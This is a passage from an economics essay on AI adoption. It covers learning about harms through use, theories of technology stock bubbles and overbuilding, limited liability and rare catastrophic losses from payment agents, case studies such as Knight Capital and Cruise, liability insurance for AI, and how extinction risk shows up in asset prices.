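Firms also learn little from using AI unless they monitor it. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor their AI systems for accuracy, changes in behaviour and misuse. Among small firms the figure is 9%. In Gans's model, full use always reveals the harm, which is much too optimistic for firms that don't monitor their systems.

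### Which harms leave time to learn

For payment agents, the disagreement comes down to how each kind of harm would come to light and how much of it people could undo:

| Harm | How people would find it | What they could undo |
|---|---|---|
| The agent often pays forged invoices | Tests before release | Nearly all of it, if the agent is not yet in use |
| The agent makes a huge error once in 10 million payments | Very large tests, a targeted search or wide use | Future use, but perhaps not the loss |
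| Agents at many banks react alike to the same news | Use at many banks, perhaps simulation | Future use, but not all the losses |
| Staff forget how to check invoices | Months or years of use | Much of it, slowly, by retraining |
| Criminals modify a model that anyone can download | Tests can show weak safeguards, but use shows the scale | Very little, because nobody can recall the copies |

Waiting is most useful for the forged invoices. *The Watchtower Imperative* argues that fixed tests before release can't detect harm that builds up over months. Gans therefore has the better case on the loss of skill, provided that firms keep enough skilled staff to go back. The downloadable model is the clearest case for caution. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds fundamental limits to how well developers can safeguard such models. A company that runs a model on its own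 computers can at least withdraw it.

Switching off an agent also does not undo the damage it has already done. In Gans's reversible case, society avoids future damage but still suffers the damage of the first period. This is acceptable if the early harm is small enough to survive, as with most of the harms he discusses, such as misinformation and lost jobs. That reasoning does not justify learning by using the technology when the early harm could be a global catastrophe.

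Harms that are both rare and irreversible are the hardest to manage, because years without trouble reveal little about them. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, a disaster has a 20% chance of being on its way and, if it is, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without it, that chance falls to 8%. If the average wait were 100 years, it would fall only to 17%. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, show that a developer in this position can grow just confident enough to continue at every step, even when a regulator with the same information would stop. They recommend a hard limit on how far the developer may go, which the regulator raises only when its own evidence of safety improves.

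## Why prices rise and collapse around a new technology

Investors also have to learn about a new technology. They price AI companies years before anyone can know what agents will earn, and revise those prices as evidence comes in. Economists disagree about whether this learning can produce a boom and a crash by itself, or whether a crash also requires speculators or too many data centres. The explanations differ on what should happen to profits, debt and idle equipment when prices fall.

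### When uncertainty makes a share worth more

Suppose a company's dividend will grow at the same rate forever. A standard formula, the Gordon growth model, gives the value of its shares as

P/D = 1 / (r − g),

where P is the price, D the next dividend, r the discount rate and g the growth rate. With a discount rate of 10% and certain growth of 5%, the shares are worth 20 times the dividend. Now suppose growth will be either 2% or 8%, with even odds. Expected growth is still 5%, but the shares will turn out to be worth either 12.5 or 50 times the dividend, which averages 31.25. Uncertainty raises their value by more than half because fast growth adds much more than slow growth takes away.

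Share prices can swing widely when they depend on the odds of fast growth. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) gives the example of shares with an equal chance of 1% or 9% growth, which are worth 55.56 times the dividend. If the chance of 9% growth drops from 50% to 40%, they are worth 46.67 times the dividend. Shareholders lose 16% of their money, even though expected growth has fallen by less than one percentage point.

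*Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2004) argues that uncertainty about growth could justify the prices of technology shares at the peak of the dot-com boom. In one example, a share sells for 50 times its dividend when the discount rate is 20%. Investors who were certain about growth would have to expect 18% a year to justify that price. If they think growth could be anywhere in a range about 14 percentage points wide, an average of 13.06% is enough.

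This price depends on a few extremely good outcomes. The top of the range is 19.99%, just below the discount rate, and 62% of the share's value comes from growth rates above 19%, which have only a 7% chance. No company can grow by 19% a year forever, so the simple formula could justify almost any price. In Pástor and Veronesi's more realistic full model, competitors can arrive at any time and wipe out a company's unusual profits, after which its shares are worth only the book value of its assets. This model still requires a lot of uncertainty to justify Nasdaq prices on 10 March 2000, but Pástor and Veronesi think the amount is plausible because it would make the shares about as volatile as they really were.

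Uncertainty about growth adds most to share prices when discount rates are low. If the discount rate rises from 10% to 12%, a share whose dividend is certain to grow at 5% a year falls by 29%, to 14.3 times its dividend. A share with even odds of 2% and 8% growth falls by 44%, to 17.5 times its dividend. Shares in a new technology may therefore fall much further than others when investors demand higher returns, even if nobody has learned anything new about the technology.

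A fair price can also be likely to collapse. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of growing by 9% a year and a 90% chance of growing by 3%. At a discount rate of 10%, its shares are worth 22.9 times the dividend. If investors learn that growth will be slow, as they will nine times out of ten, the price will fall by more than a third, to 14.3 times the dividend. But if ten such companies compete and exactly one grows fast, an investor who owns all ten loses nothing. A whole sector collapses only if the bad news is about the technology, or about how much of its value the companies can keep.

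The theory is hard to test because nobody can directly observe how uncertain investors are. Cremers and Yan proposed a test. In *Uncertainty and Valuations*, Pástor and Veronesi (2016) disputed that it was a good one but agreed that economists need to think harder about measurement.

### When success makes shares riskier

In these examples, shares fall because of bad news or a higher discount rate. Pástor and Veronesi (2009) argue in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* that good news about a technology can raise the discount rate.

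Their model has a large old economy and a new economy so small that it doesn't affect anyone's total wealth. A new technology would change productivity by an unknown amount, ψ, which could be negative. Switching the whole economy to it at once would be a gamble, so people first use it on a small scale and watch how it performs. In the simplest version, they decide on a fixed date whether to adopt it everywhere, and they do so if their estimate of ψ has reached

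−ln(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ².

Here κ is the share of existing capital lost in the conversion, γ is people's aversion to risk, σ² is the remaining uncertainty about ψ, and A measures how much time is left to enjoy the benefits. In the baseline, the economy's annual output is about 12% of its capital. Before people adopt the technology, they must believe it would raise this figure by about 4 percentage points. Only about half a point of that offsets the capital lost in the conversion. The rest compensates for the risk that the technology will prove less productive than expected after everyone has switched. About 2% of the simulated technologies meet this threshold.

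As adoption becomes more likely, the technology's risk becomes systematic. An investor with shares in a hundred companies loses little if one start-up's payment agents prove useless. But once most companies depend on similar agents, a serious fault could lower profits, wages and share prices across the economy at the same time. Investors then demand a higher return for owning shares in the company that makes the agents.

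This can lower a share's price while profits rise. The data centre that earns $100 million a year for five years is worth $379 million at a discount rate of 10%. If its earnings rise to $110 million a year but investors start to demand 15%, it is worth only $369 million. The effect is far stronger in the 2009 model, where the new economy's income lies decades ahead. Suppose people's estimate of ψ is almost exactly at the threshold on the day of the decision. The ratio between the new economy's value if they adopt and its value if they don't is

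e^(−γA²σ²),

or about 0.2 in the baseline. Its expected profits are the same in both cases, yet adoption makes its shares worth about 80% less.

Early in a successful revolution, good news about the technology mainly raises expected profits, and share prices climb. Later, good news also makes adoption more likely, which raises the discount rate, and this eventually outweighs the higher profits. When Pástor and Veronesi shorten the revolution in their model to six years to resemble the internet's, the market value of the new economy quintuples and then halves. Shares in the old economy also fall, but by less.

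The investors in the model never expect this fall. On average across all 50,000 simulations, they earn the return they expected. The rise and fall appear only when someone looks back and selects the few technologies that succeeded, as historians do.

People adopt a technology even though it makes their shares worth less, because they expect to end up richer. Their wealth in the distant future can rise even if share prices fall today. In a version of the model with competing firms, each firm adopts because it gains from using the same technology as the others. It ignores the extra risk that its decision creates for everyone else's shares, so adoption has an externality even when the technology works.

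### Why the timing of adoption matters

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, challenge this explanation because it assumes that the economy gets a single chance to adopt, on a date fixed in advance. Pástor and Veronesi also solved a version in which people choose when to adopt, and reported that their conclusions didn't change. But Gutierrez and Ready reran the original code and found that, when people choose the timing and the baseline numbers are used, share prices rise all the way to adoption without falling.

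The two papers disagree partly because the 2009 paper showed only the ratio of market value to book value for the free-timing model, and a company's value can rise while that ratio falls. Suppose a company has $10 billion of assets and a market value of $40 billion, a ratio of four. If its assets grow to $20 billion while the ratio drops to three, the company is worth $60 billion. In the free-timing model, the ratio rose and fell, but shareholders kept making money.

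A fixed decision date produces a crash because the extra risk can arrive all at once. Suppose the decision comes in year 8 of 30, and late good news raises the probability of adoption from 10% to 90%. If the economy doesn't adopt the technology then, it never will. The model treats this as adoption in year 30, so the expected adoption date jumps from year 27.8 to year 10.2. By Gutierrez and Ready's approximation, the added risk alone would cut the share price by about three-quarters. When people can adopt at any time, good news brings the expected date forward gradually from the start. The risk still lowers prices, but it never rises fast enough to outweigh the improving profit prospects.

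Gutierrez and Ready tried 16 combinations of the most important numbers, and prices did not fall in any of them. They could produce a fall only with extreme assumptions. Half of any change in profitability had to disappear within about six months, investors had to be extremely averse to risk, and the technology had to be far better than anyone expected.

They also tested the theory's distinctive prediction, that share prices in the dot-com crash fell while expected profits were still rising. They measured both forecast and actual earnings, as a share of book equity, for the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales. Profitability fell strongly along with prices. Pástor and Veronesi had themselves written in 2006 of "an unprecedented decline in the profitability" of Nasdaq companies.

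Pástor and Veronesi do not seem to have published a reply. Some of their evidence still holds, since internet shares did become more volatile and more sensitive to the rest of the market, as the 2009 model predicts. But speculation can also make prices volatile, so this evidence can't make up for the missing rise in profits. The fixed-date version may still suit a technology that depends on one big decision. If a government were due to announce on a known day whether all banks could use payment agents, the shares of agent developers could fall on news that approval had become likely. Gutierrez and Ready's version seems to fit better when companies adopt AI one by one.

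The challenge also affects current forecasts. *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), a post by economists at the European Central Bank, argues that a correction is likely whether or not investors are rational. Its argument for the rational case relies on the 2009 model and doesn't discuss the challenge to it. If Gutierrez and Ready are right, the forecast rests mostly on the post's other argument, that overconfident investors have paid too much.

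### Buying in order to resell

In the models so far, investors would pay the same price even if they could never sell. *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (Harrison and Kreps, 1978) explains why they might pay more. If investors disagree about an asset's prospects, a buyer may hope to resell it later to somebody more optimistic. The price stays high only if pessimists find it hard to bet against the asset. They normally bet against it by short selling, which means borrowing a share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less.

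*Bubbles, Crises, and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Xiong, 2013) gives the example of an asset that pays $100 after two pieces of good news, $50 after one good and one bad, and nothing after two bad. Investor A always thinks good and bad news are equally likely. Investor B agrees at first, but after good news B sees an 80% chance that the next news will be good, and after bad news only a 20% chance. Neither investor can sell the asset short.

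| | Worth to A | Worth to B | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $50 | $50 | $57.50 |
| After good news | $75 | $90 | $90 |
| After bad news | $25 | $10 | $25 |

At the start, both investors think the asset's income is worth $50. But A plans to sell to B for $90 after good news, and B plans to sell to A for $25 after bad news. Each therefore expects the asset to be worth either $90 or $25, and is willing to pay the average, $57.50. The extra $7.50 is a bubble even by a strict definition, because the price is higher than anyone thinks the income is worth.

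Scheinkman and Xiong (2002), in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, suggest that such disagreement comes from overconfidence. In their model, all investors see the same information, but two groups each overestimate the accuracy of a different part of it. As news arrives, the groups take turns being more optimistic, and the more optimistic group buys the shares from the other. Each buyer can resell to someone who will also be able to resell, so small disagreements can add up to a large bubble.

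The bubble grows when investors are more overconfident or the company's prospects are more volatile. Better information can also enlarge it, because people may disagree about what the information means. A tax of a little over 1% on each trade would greatly reduce trading but shrink the bubble by only about 10%. Even an outsider who judged all the information correctly might pay more than the current owner, because the outsider would better understand how much opinions would swing.

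This theory fits new technologies well because they have no track record. Reasonable people can start with very different opinions, and it may take years of results for them to agree. Xiong also argues that an honest financial adviser who fears looking old-fashioned may recommend a new technology too warmly. Only experienced clients allow for the exaggeration, which creates more disagreement.

The price also depends on how many shares are for sale. Suppose one investor values a share at $100, the next at $95, the next at $90 and so on, and each can afford ten shares. If 20 shares are for sale, the two most optimistic investors can buy them all, and the price is $95. If the company's founders sell 40 more, it takes six investors to buy them all, and the price falls to $75. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2005) models companies whose insiders must wait before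 selling their shares. In the model, the bubble shrinks as more shares become tradeable, and prices drop when the waiting period ends.

Scheinkman explains in *Speculation, Trading, and Bubbles* that borrowing has the opposite effect. If loans allow each investor to buy 30 shares, the two most optimistic investors can hold all 60, and the price returns to $95. If the lenders then ask for their money back, the price falls to $75 again, although nobody has learned anything new about the company. On this view, a crash can start in the credit market even when nothing is wrong with the technology or its customers.

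In an older theory of bubbles, investors who all share the same beliefs hold an overpriced asset because they expect its price to keep rising. Scheinkman objects that this can't explain why bubbles come with heavy trading, or how they arise in assets with a final payment date. The bubble in Chinese put warrants between 2005 and 2008 had both features. Eighteen companies had issued these warrants, which gave their owners the right to sell the company's shares at a set price. Share prices then rose so far that most of the warrants were almost certain to expire worthless. Xiong reports that while the warrants were practically worthless, each one changed hands more than three times a day on average. One sold for more than the largest amount it could pay.

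Uncertainty about growth can't justify such prices, so the warrants show that the hope of reselling can support a bubble by itself. They don't show how much of a technology company's share price comes from that hope, because the company's future income, unlike the warrants', is uncertain. The warrant bubble deflated gradually as the final day approached, but shares have no final day, so it is harder to say when a bubble in them will end.

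### Building past the limit of demand

An industry can build too much even if nobody speculates in its shares. Suppose five firms can each spend $2 billion on enough data centres to serve an entire new market. The firm that wins the market will earn $12 billion, and the others will earn nothing. With a one-in-five chance of winning, each firm expects a profit of

0.2 × $12 billion − $2 billion = $0.4 billion,

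so all five build. The industry ends up with five times the capacity it needs, and four firms lose everything they spent, although every firm judged its chances correctly. Overconfidence makes the waste worse. If each firm believed it had a 40% chance, it would be willing to spend up to $4.8 billion, and the five together could spend $24 billion to win $12 billion.

Firms also don't know how big the market is. While customers rent every chip on offer, a data centre owner knows that demand exceeds capacity but not by how much, and learns the limit only when chips sit idle. In 1999 the economist Joseph Zeira based a theory of booms and crashes on this kind of learning, and called the result informational overshooting. The longer growth continues, the longer people reasonably expect it to last, and the more they lose when it stops.

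Suppose a new market is equally likely to be small or large. In a small market, growth has a 50% chance of stopping each year, and in a large one a 10% chance. At the start, investors expect five more years of growth on average. After three years of growth, they are 85% sure that the market is large and expect 7.8 more years. After five, they are 95% sure and expect 8.6. If growth then stops, their forecast drops from 8.6 years to zero. The longer growth has lasted, the further the forecast falls when it stops, even though investors have reasoned correctly throughout.

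Long construction times add to the excess. If data centres take two years to build and capacity has been growing by 50% a year, projects already under way can more than double capacity after demand stops growing. Owners may then rent out their chips for little more than the cost of electricity rather than leave them idle, because the money they spent on building is gone either way. Customers benefit from the low prices, and AI use may rise while the owners go bankrupt.

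In 2007, Peter DeMarzo, Ron Kaniel and Ilan Kremer gave another reason for excessive investment. In their theory, investors know that a technology is attracting too much money but invest anyway, because they fear falling behind their peers. For example, suppose $100,000 invested in AI has a 30% chance of becoming $300,000 and otherwise becomes worthless. The expected loss is $10,000. But if the technology succeeds, neighbours who invested will outbid anyone who didn't for the best houses. For someone who would pay $50,000 to avoid being outbid, staying out has an expected loss of $15,000, which is worse than the expected loss from investing. As more neighbours invest, the pressure on the rest grows. The race between AI developers is similar, because each firm may prefer to join a contest in which all of them expect to lose money.

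Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, reproduce such cycles with a small model of supply x, demand y and investment z:

x′ = bz − dx

y′ = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

z′ = αxy − cz.

A prime stands for the rate of change. Sales, αxy, attract investment, which increases supply. Sales also use up demand, which then recovers towards a limit, u. If investment is too high, supply overshoots demand and the market begins to cycle. When several technologies stimulate one another's growth, the cycles can become chaotic, so that tiny initial differences lead to very different busts. The model can reproduce boom and bust patterns in sales of non-fungible tokens, which are digital collectibles. It is less convincing for AI, because a company that used agents to process last month's invoices needs them again this month. The model also leaves out share prices and lenders, so it can't show who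 would bear the losses.

Firms can overbuild without borrowing, but when they borrow, lenders bear some of the losses. A bank that lent $2 billion to each of the five firms would get its money back from only one. Such lending makes sense only if the bank charges enough to cover the failures, or if it, too, believes its borrowers will win. Xiong credits the economist Hyman Minsky with the view that optimism leads banks to lend too much, which increases speculation and gradually leads to a crisis.

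### Installation, crash and wide use

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Carlota Perez, a scholar of technology and economic development, describes crashes as one stage in a longer pattern. She identifies five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each lasting about half a century. In the first two or three decades, which she calls installation, investors put large sums into the new industries, funding competing companies and networks. Share prices stop reflecting profits, and a few people get very rich. A crash follows. Governments and businesses then change their rules and habits, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy in a calmer period.

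Perez argues that speculation and overbuilding serve a purpose. Investors who overpay for a network lose their money, but the network remains, and later companies can use it cheaply. She also thinks wide use of the technology depends on political choices after the crash, such as how to regulate finance and share the gains. The crash makes those choices more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

The value left after a bust depends on how long the equipment lasts. Railway cuttings and buried cables can serve for decades. A data centre's chips may be obsolete in three to five years, though its building and power supply would last longer. If demand took six years to catch up after an AI bust, most of the idle chips would never earn back their cost.

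VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* argues that bubbles in new technology can bring real benefits if shareholders, rather than lenders, finance them.

Perez's pattern is harder to test than the formal models. It rests on only five revolutions, and a historian has some freedom in deciding when each began and which crash was the turning point. An investor also can't use her account to tell whether a particular fall in prices is the great crash or a temporary drop before prices rise further.

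### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose shares in AI companies fall by half. If analysts are still raising their profit forecasts and the shares have begun to move more closely with the whole economy, that would support the 2009 model. If profits haven't changed but lenders have been calling in investors' loans or insiders have been selling, speculation is the more likely cause. Falling chip rents before the crash would suggest overbuilding.

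More than one explanation can be right about the same boom. When speculators push up a company's share price, the company can raise money more cheaply and spend it on data centres. When some of those data centres stand idle, profits fall, optimists lose the money they need to keep buying shares, and share prices may drop further than the idle capacity alone would justify. The table treats each explanation separately. "Nothing specific" means that the explanation makes no prediction of its own.

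| View | Stage | Prices | Profits | Debt | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain growth | Before | High and volatile | May be low, with a small chance of being huge | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| | During | Fall on news of slower growth or a higher discount rate | Disappoint, unless the discount rate caused the fall | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Rising systematic risk, fixed adoption date | Before | Rise | Rise | Nothing specific | Small-scale use |
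| | During | Fall, most of all for new-technology firms | Still rise | Nothing specific | Wide adoption approaches |
| Rising systematic risk, free timing | Before adoption | Keep rising, so this cause alone brings no bust | Rise | Nothing specific | Use grows when people judge it worthwhile |
| Resale to optimists | Before | Above what any owner thinks the income is worth, with heavy trading | Need not rise | Loans to optimists push prices up | May grow if firms sell costly shares to build |
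| | During | Fall as optimists run short of money or more shares come to market | Need not fall | Lenders withdraw | Need not be idle |
| Overbuilding | Before | Rise with each year of growth | High while equipment is scarce | Not necessary, but speeds up building | Full, with much more under construction |
| | During | Fall when demand reaches its limit | Fall with rents | Defaults if loans paid for the building | Idle, and still growing for a time |
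| Installation and crash | Before | Lose touch with profits | Lag far behind share prices | Easy credit | Rival networks, more than users need |
| | During | Crash | Fall, then recover with wide use | Losses, then pressure to reform finance | Idle at first, then cheap for later users |

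## When profits hide a rare large loss

In the explanations so far, a crash comes from investors' beliefs, borrowed money or idle data centres. A crash can also begin with an agent that works as its buyers hoped, earns steady profits for years and then does enormous damage.

Suppose an agent that moves money between banks earns its developer $10 million a year and has a 2% chance each year of causing $1,000 million of harm. The developer has only $100 million to lose, and limited liability protects its owners from the rest. On average, accidents cost the owners $2 million a year and cost society as a whole, including the owners, $20 million. The owners therefore expect to gain $8 million a year from an agent that costs society a net $10 million. The chance of ten years without an accident is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so after ten years the accounts will most likely show $100 million of profit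 and no losses.

Investors who ignore the hazard would value the business at 10/0.05 = $200 million, using a discount rate of 5%. If an accident would also close the business, investors who count it would pay only

(10 − 0.02 × 100) / (0.05 + 0.02) ≈ $114 million.

A clean record does little to correct the mistake. Suppose investors start out thinking that the agent is equally likely to have a 2% annual hazard or none at all. After ten years without an accident, they should still put the chance of a hazard at 45%. That chance would fall to 5% only after 146 clean years. Investors would learn much faster from an accident at a rival with a similar agent, and the developer could lose 43% of its market value in a day although its own agent had caused no accident.

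### Firms too poor to pay for the harm

Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm treats any liability above its assets as a penalty equal to its assets. He gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may also spend too little on running it safely.

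Both distortions appear in the payment agent example. Suppose monitoring costs $5 million a year and would cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 0.2%.

| Who is counting | Yearly gain without monitoring | Value of the business | Yearly gain with monitoring | Value of the business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors who ignore the hazard | $10 million | $200 million | $5 million | $100 million |
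| Owners who count their own losses | $8 million | $114 million | $4.8 million | $92 million |
| Everyone together | −$10 million | −$143 million | $3 million | $58 million |

Monitoring would make a harmful business useful, but even well-informed owners would refuse to pay for it. If investors ignored the hazard, a chief executive who paid for monitoring anyway would halve the share price.

The developer would have a stronger incentive to monitor if it had more assets to lose. Counting one year at a time, it would pay for monitoring once its assets reached $278 million if it were liable for every accident. If it were liable only when it had failed to monitor, $250 million would be enough, because monitoring would then free it from liability. Shavell finds the same pattern in general and concludes that the problem is less serious under a negligence rule. But such a rule requires courts to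 know what counts as adequate care, which is difficult with a new kind of agent.

Owners can also arrange to have less to lose. In bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid before accident victims. If the developer borrows $80 million against its assets and pays the money out to its owners, only $20 million is left for victims, and the owners' expected loss falls from $2 million a year to $0.4 million. Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, find that entrepreneurs take on too much secured debt for this reason. Paying victims first would stop the excessive borrowing, but in their model it would also weaken the incentive to take care. AI companies that borrow against their data centres may leave less for victims even if they borrow for ordinary commercial reasons.

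The effect depends on the size of the firm. A start-up with $100 million can easily cause more harm than it can pay for. A company as rich as Google could pay $1,000 million without difficulty, so limited liability would distort its decisions only for much larger disasters. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of environmental damage that find strong evidence of this distortion. He also notes that something slightly offsets it. If a firm goes bankrupt, victims could have claimed the money it spent on safety, so safety costs the owners a little less. In the example, this saves them at most 2% of the $5 million, or $100,000 a year.

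### Managers who are paid before the loss

A chief executive who stays for five years has a 90% chance of leaving before the payment agent causes an accident. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, described the same temptation among financial firms in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005). Insurance companies and pension funds sold guarantees against company defaults, which brought in fees in ordinary years but would require large payouts in rare bad ones. Their returns looked high for the risk they seemed to be taking, and investors couldn't discover their true performance within the few years that determined managers' pay.

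Hedge funds that traded bonds had a similar record. Between 1990 and 1997, their worst average monthly loss was 2.58%. In September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, they lost 6.45%, and another 6.09% in October.

Rajan adds that managers copy each other because investors forgive a loss that everyone else has suffered too. An AI company could face similar pressure. If none of its rivals pay for monitoring, a company that does looks half as profitable as the others.

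As a remedy, Rajan proposed in *The Greenspan Era* (2005) that top managers be required to invest perhaps 10% of their pay in the assets they manage and leave it there until a year after they quit. He admitted that this would not always work, since the managers of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, had owned large stakes in the fund.

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, are more pessimistic. They prove that a manager with no skill can imitate one who beats a safe investment by 10% every year. The unskilled manager sells contracts that pay out only if some unlikely event occurs, such as a sharp fall in share prices, and invests the proceeds. This earns her the extra 10% unless the event occurs, in which case the fund loses everything. She can arrange the contracts so that the fund has at least a 91% chance (1/1.1) of surviving each year and a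 38.6% chance of surviving ten. With a $100 million fund and typical fees, she can expect to earn over $40 million in those ten years while adding nothing for her investors.

Making her wait ten years for her performance bonus doesn't solve the problem. The bonus is $43 million if the fund survives, or about $17 million on average once the chance of failure is included. (Foster and Young give $43 million as the average, but they leave out that chance.) Making her invest her own money doesn't help either, because her strategy breaks even on average. A penalty large enough to keep her out would also keep out skilled managers, who could earn more by investing the deposit needed to cover it themselves. The published version, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), reaches the same conclusion about rules that take bonuses back after a loss.

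The proof relies on financial contracts with known prices, and an AI developer can't choose its hazard so precisely. But the payment agent's risk stays hidden without any trickery, and the agent is more than twice as likely as the imitator's fund to go ten years without a large loss. Foster and Young also point out that investors lose the same amount whether the manager is dishonest or has fooled herself. Similarly, a developer may sincerely believe that ten good years show its agent is safe.

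They suggest that skilled managers should show investors where their profits come from. An AI developer could likewise let outsiders see what its agents may do without approval and how often they nearly cause an accident. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can reveal a hazard years earlier. But even full openness towards investors would solve only part of the problem, because owners who know about the 2% hazard would still expect to gain $8 million a year and would want their managers to keep the agent running.

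### Knight, Cruise and Three Mile Island

Knight Capital is the simplest case because the accident clearly caused the collapse. In 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, faulty software lost the trading firm about four times its 2011 profit of $115 million. Its shares fell from $10.33 to $2.58 in two days, while the wider market fell by about 1%. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million in return for a majority stake. That December, its competitor Getco agreed to buy it for $3.75 a share.

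Limited liability can't explain the accident, since Knight had to pay for its own mistake and its owners had strong reason to prevent it. The firm seems to have underestimated the danger. The case therefore supports the argument about hidden risk better than the argument about harm to outsiders.

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors bought in 2016, lost much more value after a crash than the crash caused in direct damages. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company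 cut about a quarter of its staff in December.

Cruise later paid about $2 million in federal and state penalties, and reportedly settled with the woman for $8 million to $12 million. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into the business by December 2024, when it stopped funding robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. These reasons are plausible, because Cruise had been losing roughly $2 billion a year before the accident. Cruise lost its permits and more than a year of progress because of the accident and its response, but investors were still willing to fund robotaxis. Waymo, its main rival, kept its permits and raised $5.6 billion in 2024. Cruise might have survived if it had been losing less money each year.

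The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979 contributed less to the fall in American reactor orders than popular history suggests. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978. Electricity demand had grown much more slowly since the oil crisis of 1973, while construction costs and interest rates had risen. Utilities had cancelled dozens of orders before the accident, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978.

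The accident deepened a decline in the nuclear industry that had begun about five years earlier. Regulators tightened the rules, which delayed reactors under construction and made them more expensive, and for decades no utility ordered a new one. The accident was also a financial disaster for the plant's owner, which spent 14 years and about $1 billion on the clean-up. Property insurance covered about $300 million of that. The plant's undamaged second reactor stayed shut until 1985. Claims from the public cost the insurers only about $71 million.

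In all three cases, owners and investors bore most of the loss. The payment agent is profitable because its firm can escape a bill too large for it to pay, but none of these cases shows a firm doing that. They are better evidence that an accident can destroy a company's value than that limited liability caused the accident.

### Whether insurers will charge for the risk

Insurance could make a developer pay for a rare accident before it happens, much as Tan's proposed collateral would. Fairly priced cover of $1,000 million on the payment agent would cost $20 million a year, twice what the agent earns. With monitoring, the premium would fall to $2 million and leave the developer a profit of $3 million. A developer required to buy insurance would therefore either pay for monitoring or give up the agent.

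The firm won't buy this cover voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for harm that its owners would never have to bear. This is Shavell's explanation of why firms with few assets buy too little insurance. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe their precautions and less careful if they can't. An insurer can easily confirm that a developer has installed monitoring software, but will find it harder to check whether anyone reads the warnings.

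Insurers also need accidents to be independent. If 1,000 developers each have a separate 2% chance of an accident, an insurer can expect about 20 accidents a year and set its premiums accordingly. If they all build on the same faulty model, there may be no accidents for decades and then 1,000 at once, with $1 trillion of claims. An insurer that ignored this possibility would report steady profits until then, like Rajan's fund managers.

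Insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, has let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, which investors then valued at $500 billion, had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the amount of cover.

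These exclusions show that insurers find the risk hard to price, not that they know it is large. They also apply mainly to businesses that use AI. A company whose payment agent sends money to a forger may have to bear the loss itself, which gives it a reason to keep a bookkeeper. But if the harm falls on outsiders and exceeds the company's assets, an exclusion just means that nobody will compensate them.

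Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurance can still reduce harm, especially in catastrophes that strike people who aren't the developer's customers and so can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. He recommends requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. This insurer could fund safety research that benefits all of them, as American car insurers did when they set up an institute that crash-tests cars. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone.

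Critics of the idea cite insurers that charged too little to win customers, or helped them avoid liability through superficial compliance. Trout accepts that such failures happen, and his proposal for a single specialised insurer would remove price competition. But if that insurer misjudged the hazard, there would be no second opinion. The insurer could also collect realistic premiums only if the law made developers liable for the harm.

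### When nobody would be left to collect

An accident that killed everyone would be worse than any of these, but the risk of one would lower the developer's value less relative to other companies. Suppose a bakery earns $10 million a year, as the developer does. If the 2% hazard is $1,000 million of ordinary harm, the developer is worth $114 million and the bakery $200 million. If the hazard is human extinction, each is worth 10/0.07 = $143 million, because the bakery's profits would end on the same day as the developer's.

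Andrews and Farboodi (2026) give the general reason in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* The price of an asset depends on what it will pay in each possible future and how much investors will value the money then. Nobody values money after extinction, so payments in that future add nothing to the price. If two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on the futures in which investors survive. An investor who foresees extinction also can't profit by selling AI shares short, because nobody will be left to pay her.

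Fears about AI can even raise the price of AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which Chen had an AI system generate, presents a model in which people buy AI shares in case AI takes away their other income. Their demand pushes up the price. But this protection is useful only if the buyers are still alive.

Extinction risk should be easier to see in interest rates, because it makes all future income less valuable. This is the argument of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation:

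r = ρ + σg.

Here g is expected growth, σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption, and ρ is how much they discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it. A 2% yearly chance of extinction would raise ρ, and therefore the interest rate, by about two percentage points. People have less reason to save when they might not live to spend the money, so borrowers must offer higher interest.

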